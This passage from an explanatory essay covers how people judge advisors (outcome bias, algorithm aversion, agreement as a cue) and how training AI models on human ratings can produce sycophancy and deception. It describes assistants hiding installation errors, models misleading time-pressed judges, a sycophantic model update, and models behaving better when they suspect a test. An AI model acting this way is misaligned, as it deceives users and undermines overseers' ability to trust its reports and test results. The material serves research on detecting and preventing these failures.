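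The argument assumes that clients reward agreement. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested this in the Toulouse experiment, with 307 participants and computerised advisors that reported honestly. In each round, participants received free advice on the colour of one ball and guessed its colour. Before learning whether they were right, they could pay 5 points for the same advisor's opinion on a second ball. A correct guess earned 500 points. With seven green balls, the second piece of advice would be right about 79% of the time if the first had been green, but only 69% if it had been blue. Always guessing green would be right 70% of the time, so the second opinion was worth buying after green advice but useless after blue.

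In every version of the experiment, participants bought advice about equally often in both cases. About half didn't change their opinion of the advisor's quality. In each version, between 22% and 34% either bought all the advice on offer in every round or never bought any. The others tended to repeat their choice from the previous round if they had guessed correctly, even though each round had new advisors. Participants did use the advice when guessing colours, so they seem to have learned about the ball from it without considering what it implied about the advisor.

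The result may be partly due to people not caring what colour a ball is. Bregolin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it matched their existing views on how to invest. People may enjoy having their opinions confirmed, a motive they wouldn't have when judging reports about balls in a jar. Bregolin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Meloso and others in which human advisors did slant their reports towards what was already likely. Advisors who expect clients to reward agreement have a reason to slant their advice, whether or not clients actually reward it.

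### Experts who avoid useful tools

Clients may also judge an advisor by how he reaches his advice. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) cites several studies in which patients and other doctors thought less of physicians who relied on diagnostic aids. If using an aid looks like a sign of low ability, skilled experts have a reason to avoid it.

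Erlei and Meub tested this in an online experiment with 300 participants, in groups of three experts and three clients. One expert in each group diagnosed problems correctly 75% of the time, and the other two only 50% of the time. Clients could recognise each expert from round to round but couldn't see which one was more accurate. After ten rounds, experts could pay a small fee each round to raise their accuracy to 90%, which automatically increased their prices. In some groups the fee paid for better skills, and in others it paid for renting an algorithm, which the experts could ignore. Clients could see which experts had paid.

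| Share of rounds in which experts paid | Less able experts | More able experts |
|---|---|---|
| Better skills | About 64% | About 64% |
| Algorithm | 73% | 45% |

The gap appeared only for the algorithm. Better skills made every expert who bought them equally good, so an expert's original ability no longer mattered. With the algorithm, clients could still wonder how good the expert was without it, or whether he would use it properly. In a second experiment, the gap disappeared when there was only one round after the algorithm became available, because experts had no future reputation to build. The gap came from experts who thought clients would take renting the algorithm as a sign of low ability.

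Clients could identify the able expert only slowly from their own results, which helps explain why a quicker signal was attractive. If all experts followed their diagnoses honestly, a client's problem would go unsolved in 10% of cases with the able expert and in 20% with a less able one. She could also learn a little from the treatments she received. Even so, 15 rounds of typical results from the able expert would multiply the odds that he was the able one by only about 2.7.

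In this experiment the able experts' avoidance of the algorithm did little harm. The fee was set so that a client of an honest able expert would expect to earn the same whether or not the expert rented the algorithm, while a client of an honest but less able expert would gain if the expert rented it. Reputation therefore helped direct the algorithm to the experts who needed it, and Erlei and Meub found that experts used it less efficiently when they had no future dealings to consider. Avoiding a cheap and highly accurate tool that improves even the best experts' work would do more harm. A good mechanic who declines to consult an AI system for fear of looking incompetent could then give his customers worse advice than a mediocre one who consults it openly.

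### Which assumptions hold for AI

Concern for reputation deters dishonesty only if the advisor gains from future business. An AI model receives no fees and loses no income when a user leaves, so the incentive that keeps a garage honest doesn't apply to it directly. Its honesty has to come mainly from its training. If training happened to give a model aims that extended beyond the current conversation, it could gain by behaving well until the stakes were high. A clean record in low-stakes cases wouldn't rule this out, just as it wouldn't for a person.

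An assistant's developer has a stake in the future, and it may have more to fear from being caught than a garage does, because it treats so many people alike. Suppose a company made its assistant favour a sponsor's car parts, and each user had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding out. Among a million users, about ten would discover it, and any of them could tell the others. But faults that leave no trace stay hidden however many users there are. The risk of exposure also deters a company less if users can't easily switch to another assistant, or if the company is running out of money and doesn't expect to survive.

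A developer's concern for its reputation can also make advice worse, as the mechanic's does. After complaints that its assistant encourages needless spending, a company might train it to suggest replacing a gasket even when the radiator is cracked. Where users rarely learn whether an answer was right, the company could gain from an assistant that agrees with them. Training can produce this flattery even if nobody intends it.

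Frequent new versions make an old track record less relevant, but they have the advantage of renewing the uncertainty that Cripps and colleagues think a lasting reputation needs. Users who know that last month's version has been replaced have reason to pay attention to a new fault, so the developer can't rely on an established reputation.

Developers and independent testers also examine models before release, but this works only if behavior in tests predicts behavior elsewhere. Recent models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, which makes good test results a less reliable guide to their behavior in real use.

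A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour. But if an unfaithful model behaved better whenever it recognised a test, its results on those tests would not be evidence of faithfulness. Suppose it recognised nine tests in ten and showed a fault in 1% of the rest. A thousand clean results would then provide only as much evidence as a hundred from tests it didn't recognise. They would raise 50% confidence in the model to 73%, compared with over 99.99% if it had recognised none of the tests. Cases from ordinary use avoid this problem if the model has no reason to think they are tests, but few of them have high stakes. To learn how a model behaves when the stakes are high, testers need high-stakes test cases that it can't distinguish from real ones.

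## How people respond to outcomes they observe

The calculations so far show what a layperson could learn from outcomes if she weighed them correctly. Psychologists have tested whether people do, and have found mistakes. Some come from misleading feedback, but others persist even when people have all the information they need.

### Kind and wicked settings

In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital had a reputation for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted the disease, and he was always right because his hands were spreading the infection from one tongue to the next. His record would have passed Goldman's test of repeated success, and it wasn't due to luck.

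*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses this story to explain a distinction that Hogarth introduced in 2001. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate and links each outcome to the judgment behind it, while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing.

In the paper, whether a person's learning environment is kind or wicked depends on how the cases she learns from differ from the cases in which she will use the lesson. If they differ only by chance, the environment is kind, although she may need many cases. If they differ systematically, it is wicked, and more cases may not help. The table gives the paper's examples of a manager who hires staff using a test, and possible counterparts for an AI assistant.

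| Mismatch | Hiring | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases are missing | The manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed | The user sees results only for advice she followed |
| The cases have changed | The best candidates no longer apply | The user starts asking harder questions |
| The judgment affects the result | New staff get special mentoring, which improves their work | The user works harder on a plan because the assistant praised it |
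| The cue is irrelevant | The manager goes by physical appearance | The user goes by how fluent the answer is |

People learn less from feedback when it comes late, even if it is accurate, and someone who follows pension advice waits decades for it. In one experiment in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people learning to sort items into categories were right 82% of the time with immediate feedback and 74% with deferred feedback. The real gap was probably larger, because the researchers excluded 17 people with deferred feedback and only three with immediate feedback for failing to learn the task.

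### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides that a man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

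It can be reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome because, as Baron and Hershey point out, a bad result can be evidence about what the decision-maker knew. If the driver's leak returns, she has reason to suspect that her assistant misdiagnosed it. The students already had all the relevant information, so the outcome gave them no further evidence. Baron and Hershey call the outcome's effect on judgments in such cases outcome bias. This bias may also have contributed when buyers in the ratings experiment blamed advisors for bad luck.

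Another of their experiments is more like choosing an advisor. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 for a red card. The classmate chose once from an ordinary deck and once from a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. The students then said whether they would let the classmate choose again, and how much they would pay or want to be paid for this.

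When the classmate started with the mystery deck and won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. But the losing classmate had made the better decisions. That classmate drew a black card from the mystery deck, which is a reason to switch to the ordinary one, and then switched. The winning classmate switched even after drawing a red card.

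People can also misuse information about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. In a third experiment, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. When a physician made the decision, they rated it 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

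Participants in the two studies differed on whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. In 1988, seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said they should not. In the replication, only 44 participants said so, and even they rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones (1.71 versus 0.96). Most of the others were therefore applying a standard they accepted, so telling them to ignore luck might not change their ratings. Outcome bias may also be less reliable in moral judgments. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm an earlier finding that chance results affect how ethical a decision seems.

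Hindsight bias is a separate error, in which an outcome seems to have been more likely once people know it happened. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, who told people how a situation had ended and asked them to estimate what probability others would have given that ending without knowing it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

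The two biases can add up. If an assistant tells a driver that a gasket has an 80% chance of stopping a leak and the leak returns, hindsight bias makes the 80% seem clearly too high. Outcome bias would make the advice seem worse even if the driver still accepted that figure.

### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how people react when they see a statistical model make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a $1 bonus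 for each forecast that came close.

In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 2,367 participants in total, a forecasting model was more accurate than the human forecasters. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

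Losing some confidence in an advisor after seeing it make an error is reasonable, especially since, as *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes, people often expect algorithms to be nearly perfect. But an error is not enough reason to switch to something worse. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time by herself and thinks her assistant is equally likely to be one that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 70% of the time. After one wrong answer, the chance that it is the 90% assistant falls from 50% to 25%, and its expected accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. She should still prefer it to her own judgment, because 75% is higher than 60%.

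A user who abandons an assistant may never find out that she was wrong to do so. Hogarth and colleagues describe this as the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever hurt them early on and so never see the better results that would correct their impression. An assistant that is right 80% of the time would lose 67% of its users within five questions if they gave up on it after one error. Too much trust is easier to correct, at least where errors are visible, because the user keeps seeing results.

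Later research limits the finding. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reports that most studies find people prefer human advice, but some, including work by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, find that people prefer algorithms. The results may differ partly because of what participants had seen, since Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may trust an algorithm before they have any experience with it. Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

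Rejecting an algorithm can also be rational for the person rejecting it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who override a better algorithm because following it would make them look less able. The experts who avoided renting an algorithm in Erlei and Meub's experiment behaved similarly.

Some evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker than it looks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the US public rejected correct advice from an algorithm 45.1% of the time, and people at the West Point military academy did so 44.4% of the time. But the study counts any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, so these rates don't show that people would have trusted a human advisor more.

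### Agreement as a substitute for results

When people can't see outcomes, they can still notice how often an advisor agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2021), Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung tested whether people learn from this agreement. Participants made visual judgments and received advice from computerised advisors. Even without feedback, they could learn which advisors were accurate. They seemed to do this by treating agreement as a sign of accuracy, especially when they felt sure of their own answer. But their trust became distorted when an advisor tended to make the same errors they did.

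The table shows why agreement can be informative and when it misleads. It gives the share of yes/no questions on which each advisor would agree with a user, assuming the accurate advisor's errors are independent of the user's.

| User's own accuracy | Advisor who is right 90% of the time | Advisor who flips a coin | Advisor who always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
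| 70% | 66% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% | 100% |

A user who judges advisors by how often they agree with her will tend to pick the better one only if she is right more often than not, so this method is least useful to the people who most need advice. On questions where she is usually wrong, she will tend to prefer an advisor who guesses at random to one who is usually right. An advisor who flatters her by always agreeing will always look best to her.

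People don't always use this cue, as the Toulouse experiment on buying a second piece of advice showed.

### Opinions of AI advisors before any result

Several recent studies examine how people choose, follow or rate AI advisors without showing them what happened after anyone took the advice. These studies measure how people respond to advice when they receive it, which may differ from how they would judge it after seeing the outcome.

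*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement about decisions from agreement about reasons. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisors answered each dilemma, and participants chose which advisor they would rather ask.

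| Recommends the option that the participant's values favour | Argues from the participant's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | 29% |
| No | Yes | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it appeals to values they share. A simpler explanation is that participants looked only at which option each advisor recommended. Two advisors recommended the favoured option, so they split its supporters, who made 60% of the choices. If participants had ignored the reasons and wanted the other option 40% of the time, the shares would have been almost the same as those observed. Reasons also made no detectable difference to choices between the two advisors who recommended the same option. Adding an advisor who recommended the other option for the other reasons would have helped to test this explanation.

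The participants then considered the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would say. The advisor that matched both the participants' decisions and their reasons gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the one that matched only their reasons. The share of participants who wanted no AI advisor rose from 12% for consulting one to 27% for letting it draft a message and 38% for letting it act for them.

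In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) measured whether people followed an AI's advice. They gave 455 participants eight personal finance decisions. On each one, participants made a choice, usually saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. This group was told that the AI would give advice only when its input was judged useful, but the researchers had picked those two decisions at random. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

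| | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of silence differed significantly between the two groups, but the fall among non-experts was not significant on its own in the main analysis. Wolczynski and colleagues think the self-perceived experts found it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion, and that silence gave them a rest.

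Another explanation is that the advice itself irritated them. In the two cases where one group got silence, the AI told the other group to switch to a different good option, even if they had already chosen well. Each question had two equally good answers, so switching more often didn't always improve a decision.

Style can affect how people rate advice even when the recommendation stays the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 American adults advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation were identical. Participants rated the planner's style 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations above the AI's on nine of ten measures. Most of these differences also appeared when the advice had no label. Labelling the AI-style text as an expert's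 raised its rating for overall quality by 0.47 standard deviations compared with leaving it unlabelled.

Since the recommendation never changed, these ratings can't show which source would leave people better off. They may not even show that people prefer the way planners write, because the researchers generated the AI version first and then wrote the other two by hand. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a companion paper, reports that people's other opinions of the advice, such as its quality and whether they trusted it, explained 82.9% of the variation in how willing they were to follow it. This shows that the opinions are closely related, but not that they are correct.

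In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice compared replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline, without knowing who had written them. They ranked answers from two OpenAI models above the most popular human replies, and by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit. But nobody had followed the advice, so the raters could only predict its long-term benefit, and their rankings showed how convincing they found it.

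### What helps people learn

Knowing about outcome bias doesn't seem to be enough to avoid it. Four of the students Baron and Hershey questioned said outcomes hadn't influenced them, but all four had rated successful decisions higher. Baron and Hershey recommend that, when a decision turns out badly, people look at it again from the decision-maker's point of view. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 research by Sezer and others, who reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions before people judged them.

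Writing down predictions makes this easier. Before visiting the garage, the driver could record her assistant's prediction that a new gasket has an 80% chance of stopping the leak, her own prediction, and what would count as success. Her notes will stay the same even if hindsight changes how she feels about the 80%. After enough repairs, she can check how often the assistant's 80% predictions came true, which she couldn't do reliably from memory.

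She also needs the base rate, meaning how often a repair like this fails even when the diagnosis is right. Suppose such repairs fail 10% of the time when the diagnosis is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If she was 90% confident in the diagnosis, a failed repair should reduce her confidence to 60%. Without these figures, she might take the failure as proof of a mistake.

Knowing the base rate doesn't remove outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues let participants rate a decision about bypass surgery only after they had correctly stated how many patients die from the operation. When a physician had made the decision, the ratings still differed by 1.36 points depending on the outcome.

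Seeing several cases together may help more. The 20 students in Baron and Hershey's study saw both versions of the bypass case, and their ratings of the physician differed by only 0.90 points between versions. Their ratings of the patient's own decision differed by 0.25 points, compared with 0.86 in the replication. Many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The comparison is only suggestive because the participants and settings also differed.

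Hogarth and Soyer report stronger evidence from simulations. People watched one outcome after another of a simulated random process, then estimated probabilities. Their answers were quite accurate, even on problems that people usually get wrong. A simulation can produce in minutes cases that would take years to collect, but whoever builds it has to know the true probabilities.

Seeing many cases doesn't guarantee a good choice, however. Some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw 15 results for both themselves and the model, one at a time, and still tended to avoid the model. A running total of each side's errors might have made the difference clearer. But *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research suggesting that people's preference for algorithms weakens as they learn more about how well the algorithms perform. The driver also needs to see cases from people who ignored the advice,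 no matter how many cases she sees overall.

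## AI trained on the results that people see

People's reactions to advice affect their choice of advisor. AI companies also collect these reactions and train their models on them, so the mistakes people make in judging advice can affect the advice they get next.

### How training on ratings works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training an AI model to produce the outputs that people rate more highly. It starts with a model that has learned to continue text and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. The training then has four steps:

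1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. People say which answer they prefer.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, so that it can score new answers without asking anyone.
4. The first model writes many more answers, and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of a model before such training. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then continued with rambling text about other politicians and a legal deadline. RLHF and related methods turn such a model into one that answers questions.

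RLHF changes an advisor until its answers score well, whereas the driver's opinion of the garages she compares doesn't change how they repair cars. If a false answer earns a better rating than a true one, training makes the false answer more likely, even if nobody intends to deceive. An advisor trained this way therefore can't fully meet the fourth condition for learning from outcomes, which is that the advisor hasn't adapted its behavior to the test.

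OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Training for the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users, including by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

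Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company relied on their reaction. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. The user test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether people liked the answers.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

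Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse mathematically what RLHF does when people see only part of what an AI system has done. They call this situation partial observability. The true return, *G*, is the total value to the person of everything that happened. The observed return, *G*_obs, is the value she would infer from what she can see. The difference between them gives two kinds of error:

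*overestimation error* = *G*_obs − *G*, or zero if this is negative

*underestimation error* = *G* − *G*_obs, or zero if this is negative

With enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF favours whatever behaviour has the highest average *G*_obs, because the person can only rate what she sees.

In the main example, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can skip a difficult package, install it normally, or install it with a command that hides any error messages. The table uses invented values and an assumed 50% chance that the installation works. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know she has to fix it.

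| What the assistant does | Value if it works | Value if it fails | Average true return | Average observed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | – | – | 0 | −1 |
| Installs it and shows errors | 4 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 4 | −5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The last column depends on how the user interprets a log that doesn't mention the package. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant never tried to install it and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. She would then rate such a log at −1 (0.2 × −5), which is better than a visible failure at −3. RLHF would therefore train the assistant to hide errors, although this is the worst of the three options for her.

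A more suspicious user would prevent this. If she put the chance of a hidden failure above 60%, she would rate silence below an error message, and the assistant would no longer benefit from hiding errors. Lang and colleagues found such a threshold in their own version of the example, and their simulated assistant changed its behaviour exactly at the predicted point.

Hiding errors is an example of what they call deceptive inflation, in which the AI system's conduct raises both the average overestimation error and the average observed return compared with the best behaviour. In the table, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 2 and the observed return from 0.5 to 1.5.

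Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. The AI system reduces the average underestimation error but also lowers the true return. Suppose another package installs silently when all goes well, which is worth 4 to the user. The assistant can also print a long log, which she dislikes, so the same success is then worth only 3. If she thinks silence is equally likely to mean success or that the assistant did nothing, silence looks worth 2, so the assistant will learn to print the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

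Their main theorem compares the behaviour that RLHF selects with the truly best behaviour. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that what the person sees depends only on what happened, without random noise. The proof is short:

1. The average observed return equals the average true return, plus the overestimation error, minus the underestimation error.
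2. The selected behaviour has a higher observed return than the best behaviour but a lower true return.
3. Its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must therefore be larger.
4. This is possible only if overestimation has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has fallen, which is overjustification.

### Correcting for what the judge cannot see

The problem arises partly because ordinary RLHF treats ratings as if people had seen everything. A developer who knew what users believe when they see each log could account for those beliefs. In the first example, the developer would know that a low rating for silence partly reflects the user's fear of a hidden failure.

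Lang and colleagues show that this correction works only if the ratings, combined with the user's beliefs, fit exactly one set of values. If different sets of values would produce the same ratings, no amount of data can show which set is the user's. They call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity.

The ambiguity disappears in the example with the long log, so the developer can work out what the user wants. It remains in the example with hidden errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The developer can only learn the average value the user places on these two kinds of success from the ratings. The ratings are compatible with the absurd idea that she loves successes in which the assistant would have hidden any errors, and an assistant trained on that idea would hide errors.

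In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. RLHF corrected for the user's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that, where no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the user's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values.

Outside a simulation, the hard part is finding out what people believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong movement. A developer who knew about this illusion could correct for it, but according to the paper, nobody can model people's beliefs precisely. Beliefs can also change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*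 (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about the AI system's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

### Do judges approve more wrong answers?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects human judges. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. Judges had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The table shows the results for rewards designed for each task.

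| | Questions, before RLHF | Questions, after RLHF | Programs, before RLHF | Programs, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% | 58.5% | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 41.0% | 65.1% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, judges approved 6 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but the models were hardly more accurate. On the questions, the judges' accuracy was worse than chance. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests judges tried.

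Approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Even if the judges had approved every correct answer, they would have been only 2.4 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one before RLHF (1 / 0.41), and only 1.5 times as likely afterwards.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examine the code and describe serious problems. The reward model never received the passages that the questions were about, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model that answered the questions received passages cut so short that about 87% of them no longer contained the answer. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges have limited information too.

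When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't use human judges. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has caused problems in products trained on users' ratings.

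The original figures therefore can't show how much well-run training misleads people. They suggest what to expect when neither the advisor nor the judge can find the right answer, because training can then reward little except persuasiveness. Laypeople are often in the judge's position. With the full passages, the model could and did gain by being right.

### How a small bias grows in training

More recent research has concentrated on agreement with users. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight preference among judges can have a large effect on a model. In their idealised account of training, the odds of one kind of answer change as follows:

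*odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)*

This simple form applies when all answers of the same kind get the same score. The reward gap is the difference between the two kinds' scores, and *β* measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. If judges prefer one kind of answer in 60% of comparisons, the standard method of fitting a reward model gives a gap of about 0.4. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before training:

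| Strength of training (*β*) | Agrees, if 60% of judgments favour agreement | Agrees, if 60% of judgments favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training amplifies judges' good and bad preferences alike, so its effect depends on which way they lean. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer, and used publicly available reward models to score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. For about 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others.

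RLHF is not the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Most of the sycophancy was there before the models learned from preferences. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is compatible with the amplification theory, which predicts an increase only where the rewards favour agreement. But it means a company can't make its assistant candid just by ignoring users' ratings, because the example answers used earlier in training matter too.

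Collecting more ratings of the same kind won't solve the problem either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users rated the models that had these harmful effects as better and more trustworthy, and were more willing to use them again.

### Asking for ratings after the result

Hindsight feedback is a rating given after the rater has seen what the advice led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, use it to stop advisors from gaining by raising false hopes. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

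- The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given what she believes after talking to the advisor.
- The hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world, whose view of the facts doesn't depend on what the advisor told her.

If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the foresight value rises as soon as the customer believes it. The claim affects the hindsight value only through what she buys. If she buys the television because of the claim, the hindsight value falls.

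Liang and colleagues tested the idea with AI models that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The advisor saw the prices and eight features of three options, though the description left some features unspecified. Another AI model played the customers, who had to ask about the features. Customers stated a requirement, chose one option or none, and rated the advisor. In one version, they rated the advisor right after deciding. In the other, they first saw a simulated result, such as whether the product met their requirement.

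The researchers scored each decision's true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. If the product met the requirement, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows averages for one of the shopping advisors.

| When customers rated the advisor during training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
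|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the advisor's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers delighted, but they would have been better off buying nothing. Immediate ratings also made advice about restaurants and courses less useful, while hindsight ratings made it more useful. Hindsight training in the shopping setting also made a model more truthful on a separate set of tests for false statements, where it scored 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.44 before either kind of training.

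The researchers then tested two trained shopping advisors on 200 people, who asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the advisor from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could return it. Everyone rated the advisor again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
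| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could barely tell the two advisors apart until they saw the results. Immediate ratings were unrelated to true utility for the advisor trained on that kind of rating, but they predicted it for the other advisor. Whether a quick rating is informative can therefore depend on how the advisor was trained. The study covered only shopping, and its human participants only tested the advisors. AI models provided all the ratings used in training.

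### Why a simulated result can be enough

Letting real people suffer the results of bad advice to train the advisor would be slow and sometimes unethical. A simulation avoids both problems. It doesn't have to be very accurate, but the advisor must not be able to improve the simulated result by making the customer more optimistic.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the simulation is wrong about suitability 20% of the time, an unsuitable television will score −0.6 on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1). That is worse than buying nothing, so the AI doesn't benefit from lying to make a sale. In this example, it would benefit only if the simulation were wrong more than half the time.

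The simulation's errors do more damage if the advisor can find and exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes an AI system that proposes changes to language models and earns rewards based on another model's predictions of how well those changes will work. When the predictor stayed fixed, it became less reliable as the system changed. A company that uses simulated results would therefore need to keep checking them against real ones.

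### Results that hindsight misses

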